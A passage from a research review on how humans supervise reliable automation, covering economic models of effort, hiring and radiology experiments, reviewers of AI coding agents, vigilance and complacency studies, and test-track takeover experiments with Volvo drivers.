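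The reasoning applies to supervisors only by analogy. If a manufacturer pays for more of the damage when its system fails, it has more reason to improve the system, but the supervisor has less money at stake and so less reason to watch. A driver still risks injury however much the manufacturer pays, and so has a reason to watch that an office worker approving an AI's decisions does not.

### Why an organisation might want a less reliable AI

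An organisation that needs its staff to stay alert has a related problem, because it can choose its AI but cannot directly choose how hard people work. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse an organisation that has to pick a project. The AI identifies the best project with probability E. A worker who makes an effort e learns what the projects are worth with probability e. If the AI has the final say, the worker's knowledge matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the worker's best effort satisfies

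marginal cost of effort = (1 − E) × b

where b is the worker's benefit from the project they like best. This is the driver's condition again, with the AI's failure probability 1 − E in place of f. Giving the worker the final say strengthens the incentive, because the worker can then overrule the AI in favour of a project they prefer. Effort still falls as the AI improves, unless the worker gains nothing from the AI's choice.

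In a simple case, with an effort cost of e²/2 and b = 1, the worker chooses e = 1 − E, where E is the chance that the AI succeeds. The chance that both the AI and the worker fail is E(1 − E), which is zero without an AI, 25% with one that succeeds half the time, and 9% with one that succeeds 90% of the time. Joint failure is most likely with a mediocre AI, much as Koopman and Osyk's valley lies between frequent failures and almost none.

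The organisation's expected benefit, as a fraction of the maximum, is

E + (1 − E)² × α

where α is how much the organisation values the worker's favourite project compared with its own. If α is 0.8, the organisation gets 0.80 without any AI, 0.69 with an AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time, and 0.80 again when the AI reaches 75%. Between 37.5% and 75%, improving the AI helps, but having no AI would be better still. Below 37.5%, the organisation would gain by making the AI less reliable. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards choices the worker dislikes, so that the worker puts in effort to avoid them.

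None of this applies to a perfect AI, which is always best. A better AI also always helps if the worker's effort barely responds to the AI's quality, or if the worker's interests are far enough from the organisation's, which in this example means an α of 0.5 or less.

Drivers and car makers have similar interests because both want to avoid crashes, and the model leaves the most room for an AI to backfire when interests are similar. But the worst outcome in the model is that the organisation does nothing and gains nothing, whereas a car that fails can kill someone. Deliberately adding failures to keep drivers alert would therefore be a dangerous remedy.

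### A threshold at which effort collapses

Effort can also decline suddenly. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a person and an AI producing a piece of work together. The AI helps with probability q and otherwise contributes nothing, and the person must decide how hard to work before knowing whether it will help.

In the simplest case, each unit of effort adds β to the output until the work is complete, and costs the person c. Suppose the AI can finish the whole job when it works. Effort then makes a difference only when the AI fails, so a unit of effort is worth (1 − q) × β. The person works as long as this is at least c, which gives a threshold of

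q* = (β − c) / β

With β = 1 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 80% reliability. At that level, a person without relevant skill does the entire job, so the work is always complete. At 81%, the person does nothing, and expected output drops from 1 to 0.81. Output then rises with reliability but returns to 1 only when the AI is perfect. If the person is skilled enough to do half the job without effort, output drops only to about 0.91.

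Effort drops abruptly in this case because costs and benefits are linear. If they were curved, it would decline more gradually. Like the driver, the person ends up slightly better off, because output falls by 0.19 while the effort saved is worth 0.2.

Aouad and colleagues show that output can fall even if the AI's reliability stays the same and it becomes more capable when it works. This happens when the returns to extra input diminish at an accelerating rate. If the rate slows instead, a more capable AI always raises output. The result also depends on the person committing effort before seeing how the AI performs, and it disappears if they can fully adapt afterwards. In a car, a timely takeover request would let the driver adapt, but many Level 2 failures come without one.

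### Evidence from recruiters and radiologists

The main experimental test of these ideas comes from hiring. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* begins with a similar model, in which a recruiter personally checks an application only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt. Checking always gives the right answer, so accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless and the recruiter checks everything. It is perfect again when the AI is flawless, but lower in between. In the model, recruiters also do better if they trust the AI less than its accuracy warrants.

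For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform and gave each of them 44 résumés for a software job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

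Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They judged four résumés unaided and eight with the AI, learning each time whether they had been right. The main results cover the last 32 résumés, which came without feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, the figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus that AI's estimated effect.

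| AI's accuracy | Correct decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per résumé | Clicks per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI, a clear difference. The evidence that they also made better decisions is much weaker. The difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), and the difference in the confidence-weighted score is borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and initial accuracy). The two groups also did not differ significantly in clicks, which show how much of each résumé people opened.

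The title's image also doesn't quite fit the results. Recruiters with the 85% AI worked about as long on each résumé as those without AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people look harder, rather than the better one making them less attentive. Recruiters with the better AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted all its advice, so their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. Unlike the recruiters in the model, real recruiters were often wrong when they checked for themselves.

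Experienced recruiters gained more than the others did from the weaker AI, but less from the near-perfect one. The weaker AI raised correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points among the 72% who said they had considerable experience in recruiting, and by 0.4 points among the rest. The near-perfect AI raised them by 10.9 points for experienced recruiters and 16.8 for the others. Experienced recruiters seem to have relied more on their own judgement, which helps when the AI is poor and hurts when it is excellent. The groups compared are small, and some of the effects are not statistically significant.

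The experiment lasted about an hour, and even the better AI was wrong on roughly one résumé in seven, so the results provide little guidance on a machine that fails once in thousands of hours. The experiment also measured mistakes but not how much harm each one did.

*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced readers rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI. They rated 79.7% correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. This is strong evidence of automation bias, but it doesn't show that the readers chose to save effort or that a more reliable AI would have misled them more often.

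### Skill and the reliability paradox

Making less effort can also reduce skill over time. Aouad and colleagues model people whose skill grows when they make an effort and otherwise fades at a steady rate. In the model, more help from an AI never lowers output at a given level of skill, but it tends to lower people's skill, so average output can still fall. Output falls only if skill fades quickly, which is more likely with new or advanced skills than with basic ones. Aouad and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those using AI scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding and were not significantly more productive.

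Bauer gives a formula for how much work people must keep doing themselves, and credits the result to Singh and colleagues (2026). Four quantities matter:

- h is the share of cases that people work through themselves.
- π is the AI's failure rate.
- φ is how fast people learn from working on cases where the AI fails.
- γ is how fast skill erodes when people leave the work to the AI.

Skill grows at a rate of φ × π × h and erodes at a rate of γ × (1 − h). The two balance when

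h = γ / (φπ + γ)

For radiology, Bauer uses π = 0.10, φ = 0.40 and γ = 0.45. This gives h = 0.45 / 0.49, so radiologists would have to handle about 92% of cases themselves to avoid losing skill, and could leave only 8% to the AI. If the AI's failure rate halved to 5%, they would have to handle 96%. Bauer calls this the "reliability paradox", in which a better AI gives radiologists fewer failures to learn from while their skill erodes as fast as before.

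Bauer chose the parameters to give a rough order of magnitude and did not estimate them. A colonoscopy study was one influence on the radiology figure. In that study, doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they had worked with AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other researchers dispute that the AI caused the drop, and a correction to the study has been published.

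The assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures matters even more. If people learn half as much from checking a correct result as from dealing with a failure, the share for radiology drops from 92% to 67%. If they learn just as much, the paradox disappears. Drivers practise steering and spotting hazards on every manual trip, whether or not the automation would have failed, so the formula probably overstates how much manual driving they need. It may be more accurate for the narrower skill of recognising when the automation is about to fail. The formula also shows what keeps skill constant, not what minimises harm, and some loss of skill may be acceptable if failures become much rarer.

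### How closely people review coding agents

AI coding agents, which write software and run commands, now provide large amounts of data on supervision outside the laboratory. People supervise them by approving individual actions and reviewing the finished code.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes from AI agents in public projects during 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

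The agents may have improved, which would make it sensible to approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they looked for indirect signs. The code changes did not get smaller, and approvals tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This makes it unlikely that reviewers became more lenient in general, but it doesn't rule out better agents. The trend also didn't hold for everyone, and 28% of reviewers became less approving.

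In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, general code-review habits were unrelated to how often people approved an agent's actions without close review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did this more often, so scrutiny may be weakest where people delegate most.

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, an AI company with a product to promote. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company has replaced most approval requests in its coding agent with an automated check. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

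The decline within a session fits both fatigue and a growing belief that requests are harmless, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked through faster from the start. The low overall rate may not carry over to ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. L was therefore close to zero, and the theory predicts that they would pay little attention.

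In Anthropic's data, real users approve 97% of requests to carry out individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they pay attention selectively as well as approving routinely. Most individual actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, and users can correct more per minute of reading when they review a plan.

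The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study of how people use the same agent. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of 9% compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble instead. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, on which it needed more correction.

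## Laboratory experiments on watching reliable automation

Nobody knows how many bad changes people have missed when reviewing coding agents, but experimenters can count the misses when they plant the faults themselves. Psychologists began doing this in the 1940s, using tasks that involved no automation. They later added machines that catch most of the faults and leave the rest to a person.

### Long watches and rare targets

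During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar and sonar operators missed signals towards the end of a shift. In an experiment published in 1948, people watched the single hand of an unmarked clock face for two hours and reported the occasional step that was longer than the rest. Detections fell by 10 to 15% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that.

People doing vigilance tasks have raised adrenaline levels, so the vigilance decrement is not a sign that watching is restful. The raised levels fit the economic models' assumption that attention takes effort. The signals in these tasks are more common than the failures of a good machine. Grier (2003) reports that they make up 2% to 5% of events in a typical laboratory task and may be rarer in real work.

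A fall in detections need not mean that people see less well. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone can tell signals from non-signals, regardless of how ready they are to report one:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who reports 90% of signals and 10% of non-signals has a d′ of about 2.56. Someone who reports 70% and 2% has nearly the same d′ but needs stronger evidence before reporting a signal. In most vigilance experiments, false alarms fall along with detections, and d′ hardly changes. A driver who changed in this way would miss more failures and make fewer unnecessary takeovers, both of which would lower the intervention rate.

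People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short searches. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also gave up much sooner on pictures without a tool when tools were rare.

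A perfectly rational searcher would also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. For example, a searcher with a d′ of 2.56 might catch 90% of targets when half of all pictures contain one. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, that searcher's best policy at 1% prevalence is to report a target only when the evidence favours it by at least 99 to 1, which catches only about 30% of targets. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy again catches 90%. Whether a high miss rate is a mistake therefore depends on how bad misses are, and in most laboratories they matter very little.

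When targets are even rarer, people miss a larger share of them. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches for illegal items by people playing a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Low expectations may not be the only cause, because players also get little practice at recognising items they rarely see.

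Some of these misses happen because searchers answer too quickly. In other experiments, searchers who were allowed to correct their last response caught mistakes they had just made. A driver may also have time to correct a miss if the hazard stays in view for several seconds, but not at 75 mph when the car ahead swerves and reveals it.

### Constant and variable reliability

In the best-known experiment on complacency, a machine handles most of the faults for the person. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the main experiment, which involved 24 adults.

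Each person did two jobs by hand, keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick and keeping two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps. Meanwhile, an automated system watched four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments. Usually, the system detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected the fault in four seconds. When the system missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key. After ten seconds, the fault disappeared whether or not anyone had responded.

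For some people, the system caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every ten-minute period, and for others it caught nine (56.25%). For everyone else, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. People with constant and variable reliability therefore had the same average number of failures to catch, four and a half every ten minutes.

Parasuraman and colleagues expected constant reliability to be worse for attention than changing reliability. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who keep meeting something in the same form settle early on a view of it and stop questioning it. People are likely to do this with a system that behaves the same way in every block.

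The difference in detection was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every ten-minute block after that. The 1993 paper describes detection under constant reliability as substantially worse after about 20 minutes. After the fourth block, people using automation with variable reliability were catching over 80% of the failures, while detection stayed low among those using automation with constant reliability. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters turned the automation off, so people had to catch all 16 faults themselves. Those used to constant reliability improved but still caught fewer faults than the others.

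People whose automation varied in reliability seem to have caught more failures without doing worse at their other tasks, since tracking and fuel management did not differ significantly between the groups. Response times did not differ either. In this experiment, inattention led people to miss failures altogether rather than catch them late.

Among people whose system had constant reliability, those with the 87.5% system detected failures about as well as those with the 56.25% system. If both groups missed the same share, the less reliable system left 3.5 times as many faults uncorrected, because it failed seven times every ten minutes instead of twice. Constant reliability made people less attentive, but higher reliability still reduced the number of faults that nobody caught. The subgroups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in detection between them.

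The effect disappeared when monitoring the gauges was the only task. People then caught failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Competing work therefore seems necessary for the effect, at least in half-hour sessions with frequent faults. A Level 2 driver is supposed to have no competing work, but a phone or navigation screen can introduce it at any time.

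The experimenters warned people that the automation was not fully reliable and that they had to catch what it missed, but also told them to focus on the two manual tasks. People may have neglected the automation partly because they were following this instruction, which may help explain why detection was so low with constant reliability. The instructions cannot explain the gap between constant and variable reliability, because everyone received the same ones.

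### Automation that fails once or twice

In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman pointed out that experiments usually fit several failures into one session. People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, presumably because they now know that the machine can fail. An average detection rate can therefore hide a poor response to the first failure, which may be the only one a driver with a reliable system encounters.

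In *Near-Perfect Automation* (2023), 73 people spent 40 minutes monitoring three automated search feeds that made only two errors in total, a missed target and a false alarm. Only 34% of people noticed the missed target, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, while 67% noticed the false alarm.

A false alarm draws attention to something the person can check, while a miss gives no prompt. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three displays at once. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse when the workload was high. The results of both experiments fit the difference between requested and unprompted interventions.

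Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied levels of reliability closer to those of real equipment. People flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. To see how people handle an isolated failure, Bailey and Scerbo also had the automation fail just once over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which was worse when the displays were more demanding and deteriorated as people gained experience with the system. This last result is evidence against the idea that drivers will learn to supervise better with time.

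Trust rose with reliability in these experiments, and monitoring fell as trust rose. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, also found that people who reported trusting automation more, having more confidence in it and using it more often were worse monitors overall. Trust may well make people monitor less, but poor monitoring can also sustain trust, because a person who misses the machine's errors has little reason to distrust it.

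Bailey and Scerbo's finding that high reliability impairs monitoring seems to conflict with the 1992 report, in which reliability made no difference. In the 2019 experiment, too, detection was mostly the same on displays with 70%, 85% and 95% reliability. One explanation is that reliability has little effect on attention when failures come every few minutes, but attention drops once failures are so rare that people stop expecting them. This would fit Koopman and Osyk's valley of degraded supervision. But the experiments used different tasks, and in 2019 each person watched all three displays together, so trust in the whole system may have reduced the differences between displays. A firmer answer would require testing the same task at every level of reliability, from frequent failures to a single one.

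People can still perform better with more reliable automation, even when they pay less attention. In another experiment, people watched for faults with the help of alarms that were about 69% to 94% reliable and sometimes missed one. Everyone with an alarm did better than people without one, and those with the most reliable alarm did best. People with the least reliable alarm paid more attention, much like Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the weaker AI, but they still performed worse and their other work suffered.

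### The lumberjack effect

A separate line of research varies how much the machine does instead of how often it fails. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves performance and reduces workload when it works but makes performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a navigation aid for surgeons in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. A more automated aid should help a surgeon work faster and more accurately, but it should also hurt the surgeon's performance more when it fails.

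Wickens and colleagues base the idea on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They first had to define the degree of automation. A machine can help at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, it might draw attention to an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the pump that delivers the drug. Other things being equal, one system has a higher degree of automation than another if it helps at a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

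Because the experiments used such different tasks, the researchers ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at 0 and more automated conditions at 1, 2 and so on. They also ranked the results, giving conditions different ranks only if they differed by a statistically significant amount. For each experiment, they then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if an outcome always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls and about 0 if there is no consistent relationship. They then averaged the taus.

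| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Under 0.001 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Performance on the automated task after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |

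The benefit in routine work is clear, but the cost after a breakdown is less certain because it appeared in only five of the nine experiments that measured it. The p-values are also one-sided, meaning they test only for an effect in the predicted direction. Two-sided p-values would be twice as large, and only the benefit in routine performance would be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

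The effect seemed strongest in six experiments where some systems only helped people understand the situation and others also chose an action. In these experiments, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Choosing an action may help people keep track of what is going on, so leaving that choice to the system could make them less prepared if the automation fails. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and the researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the data, so the −0.90 is tentative.

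Tau also measures how consistently an outcome moves, but not how far. An average of −0.34 could come from people who were slightly slower after a breakdown or from people who could not cope at all, so the meta-analysis is hard to use for calculating expected damage. Its breakdowns were also complete, and people had to resume the whole task by hand. That is closer to the moment after a Level 3 takeover request than to a Level 2 car silently failing to brake.

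### Does the effect hold for experts?

All but four of the 18 experiments used students, and most of the tasks were simple. Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, whether such data should guide the design of complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then tested the idea on licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator.

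Eight crews worked through realistic procedures under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing help from a computerised system. In each scenario, a valve that should have closed stayed open. More automation did not make the crews measurably worse at handling the fault, and it did not reduce their workload. Their situation awareness rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

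In their reply the same year, Wickens and colleagues argued that the study did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the automation. In the study, the valve failed while the system that guided the crews kept working. More help from a working system could well make a broken valve easier to handle. This is a serious objection to treating the result as a refutation. The objection would be weaker for automation that depends directly on the broken part, since real systems often fail because an underlying sensor or valve has failed.

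The measure of situation awareness was also weak. Crews rated how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They gave these ratings after each scenario, when they may already have worked out what had gone wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning also did not measure routine performance, so they could not weigh the benefits of automation against its drawbacks. The crews reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance had not changed, but Wickens and colleagues regard it as evidence for the effect.

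With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions reliably detects only differences larger than about one standard deviation in how much the crews' scores changed, so the experiment can't rule out smaller ones. Every scenario also included a stuck valve, which was unlikely to surprise the crews after the first scenario.

The meta-analysis makes a trade-off plausible for novices doing simple tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning give a good reason not to assume the same for trained crews, but their study can't rule it out. There is little other evidence on experts. In an experiment with 20 experienced air traffic controllers, an aid for predicting conflicts between aircraft improved performance when it was reliable (p = 0.01). When it was unreliable, controllers tended to do worse with it than without it, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Wickens and colleagues accept that the question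 remains open for complex work.

### How much watching would have been enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection to research on complacency. A missed failure doesn't prove that the supervisor was complacent, because even someone who monitors as well as possible will miss some failures when other tasks need attention. To show complacency, researchers have to work out the best rate of monitoring and then show that people monitored less often than that.

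In the 1993 experiment, for example, a fault stayed on the gauges for ten seconds. Someone who glanced at them every ten seconds would catch every fault, assuming that one glance was enough to recognise it. Glancing every 20 seconds would catch half of the faults, and every 30 seconds a third. If the tracking and fuel tasks deserved most of a person's time, a glance every 20 seconds might have been the best compromise, and ideal monitoring would then have detected only 50% of the faults.

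*Complacency* is the wrong word for that kind of miss, but the fault still goes uncorrected, so Moray and Inagaki's objection affects who or what is to blame more than the expected damage. If supervisors already monitor as well as they can and still miss half the failures, telling them to try harder won't help, and the designer has to change the task or the machine.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides a benchmark for how people should divide their attention between tasks in a flight simulation. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the strategy with the lowest penalty was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. In earlier data, people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time. According to the paper,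 this improvement is inconsistent with complacency, because a complacent person's monitoring should get worse.

That argument counts more strongly against complacency that grows during a session than against complacency that sets in early and then partly wears off. The benchmark also depends on how it values monitoring. In the economic model of a driver's attention, the best level of attention falls as failures become rarer. A model in which the best level is the same at every level of reliability must value monitoring differently.

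Eye tracking lets researchers record where people look instead of inferring it from what they miss. In the 2019 experiment with three displays, people divided their attention roughly equally, although the 70% reliable display failed six times as often as the 95% reliable one. Ignoring reliability could be the right strategy under the sampling model, but under the economic model, people watched the most reliable display too much or the least reliable one too little. Neither interpretation suggests that they neglected a display because it seldom failed.

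In the 2025 eye-tracking study *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, people with higher trust looked sooner, longer and more often at displays inside the vehicle, especially a tablet. The paper suggests that very high trust may draw attention away from displays that need monitoring. These gaze measurements are better evidence of a shift in attention than a missed failure would be, but they don't show how much looking at the tablet was too much.

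The strongest answer to Moray and Inagaki may come from the 1993 experiment itself. Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught far more failures than the others and did no worse at tracking and fuel management. If the others could have done the same, they could have monitored more closely without doing worse at their other tasks. The remaining defence is that closer monitoring takes effort, and people who lose nothing by missing a failure have no reason to make it. That might be a sensible choice for them, but they would still be doing less than their instructions required.

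### From gauges to deployed systems

The automation in these experiments failed far more often than a good commercial system does. The 87.5% system in the gauge task failed 12 times an hour. A car that fails once every 10,000 miles, at an average of 50 mph, fails once in 200 hours, so the gauge system failed 2,400 times as often. Even the search feeds in *Near-Perfect Automation* made two errors in 40 minutes.

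Researchers can't easily close this gap. If each person meets only one failure, each provides only one result, so a precise estimate of the miss probability requires hundreds of people. Each would first need to spend many hours with a machine that worked perfectly. The 1993 participants spent two hours on the task in total, while a car owner may use the automation for a year before it first fails badly. Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring declined with experience suggests that short experiments underestimate the problem.

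Low stakes may have the opposite effect. A fault on a simulated gauge went away after ten seconds and hurt nobody. Drivers have strong reasons to watch that students in a computer lab lack, so they may miss fewer failures than the experiments imply. On the other hand, participants usually know that someone is measuring them, unlike a driver alone on a motorway, and this may make them more attentive.

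Experimenters also tend to make failures random, so people cannot learn when to expect them. Real failures often have a pattern. A driver may learn that a car performs poorly at roadworks or in low sun, and watch more closely in those conditions. This knowledge can make supervision safer than one would expect from the average miss rate, but it doesn't help with kinds of failure the driver has never seen.

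Some of these differences would make the miss rate higher in the laboratory than on a road, and others would make it lower, so a laboratory miss rate is a poor estimate of the rate on a road. The experiments are better evidence that competing work, predictable automation and rare failures can each make people less likely to notice a failure.

Laboratory experiments on watching reliable automation provide almost no evidence about harm per accident, because they measure detection instead of damage. If researchers record only whether people prevented the accident, a driver who brakes slightly too late and one who never brakes both count as misses. Average response times don't solve this problem, because they leave out people who never responded, and a ten-second response limit cuts off the longest delays. To find out whether inattention makes accidents worse, researchers need a task in which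 a late response has physical consequences, such as driving a simulated car towards an obstacle.

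## Simulator and test-track experiments with drivers

In these experiments, a car drives itself for a while, usually in a simulator, while the person in the driver's seat either watches the road or does something else. The experimenters then stage a problem, such as a stationary car in the lane. The car may sound a takeover request or give no warning. Instruments record when the person looks up, touches the wheel, brakes or steers, and whether the car hits anything.

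These recordings could provide two of the quantities in the formula for expected damage. The share of people who crash is the miss probability for that failure, and the impact speeds show how bad the crashes would be. But most researchers have measured response times, some have counted crashes, and very few have reported impact speeds.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

In 2018, researchers at Volvo Cars published three experiments on a Swedish test track. The 106 participants were Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another car, mostly at 70 km/h, with no other traffic around. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around either a stationary inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, which the XC90 would reach about three seconds later.

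In the first experiment, the XC90 braked for an obstacle by itself, so nobody could crash. The experimenters told 30 people that the car was designed to drive itself for the whole trip, but that they should still supervise it. All 30 looked away from the road for more than two seconds at a time, and 11 for more than eight. The longest glance away lasted almost 40 seconds, and one person was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one person steered before the car began to brake.

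In the other two experiments, the XC90 did not respond to the obstacle, and the researchers tried to keep people attentive. All 76 participants got a warning if they looked away for too long. Half of those in the third experiment also got one if they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds. The 16 people in the second experiment read a two-page manual about their duty to supervise. The 60 in the third had half an hour of training, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and showed a video of what to do.

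People watched the road much more closely as a result. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, they looked ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. But 21 of the 76 people (28%) still crashed.

| Obstacle | Preparation | Warnings | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish bag | Manual | Eyes | 5 of 16 |
| Rubbish bag | Training | Eyes | 4 of 15 |
| Rubbish bag | Training | Eyes and hands | 4 of 15 |
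| Stationary car | Training | Eyes | 3 of 15 |
| Stationary car | Training | Eyes and hands | 5 of 15 |

The differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. A sensible driver might choose to run over a rubbish bag, but in the third experiment just as many people hit the car as the bag, eight out of 30 in each case.

To avoid a crash, drivers had to watch the road and also realise that the car would not deal with the obstacle. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled thinking at first that the car might handle it. This was a natural expectation, since the XC90 had spent half an hour slowing whenever the car ahead did, and that experience seems to have influenced drivers more than the training. Those who crashed also rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others.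 But drivers gave these ratings afterwards, and someone who has just failed to act may cite trust as the reason.

The obstacle had been briefly visible on a curve, 14 seconds before the car would reach it. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they hadn't noticed it then, although video showed that they had been looking towards it.

The Volvo researchers stress that people crashed with their eyes on the obstacle, and in the second experiment all five who crashed were looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. In the third experiment, however, about six of the 16 who crashed glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who avoided a crash. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Wrong expectations probably explain many of the crashes, and badly timed glances may have contributed to others.

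Hands-on-wheel warnings made no measurable difference to the number of crashes. Nine of the 30 people with the warnings crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without them. Seven of the nine in the warning group were holding the wheel beforehand. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

An earlier failure did not clearly help either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 people let it drift until it corrected itself. When the bag appeared 15 minutes later, 31% of the 16 crashed, compared with 27% of the people in the third experiment who faced the same bag without an earlier failure. In laboratory experiments, people usually do better after the first failure, but drivers may learn little from a drift about how the car handles obstacles. The two groups had also been trained differently.

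The 28% is a measured miss probability for one kind of failure in one setting, and it may not apply on real roads. Two experimenters rode in the car, and some participants said they had assumed hitting the target would not be dangerous. Nobody drove the same route by hand, so the experiments can't show how many people would have crashed without automation. All the experiments used the same highly reliable system, so they show that people can supervise such a car badly, but not that they would have supervised a less reliable one better.

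### How long a takeover takes

Most takeover research measures how quickly drivers respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all of them in simulators. Takeover time ran from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button.

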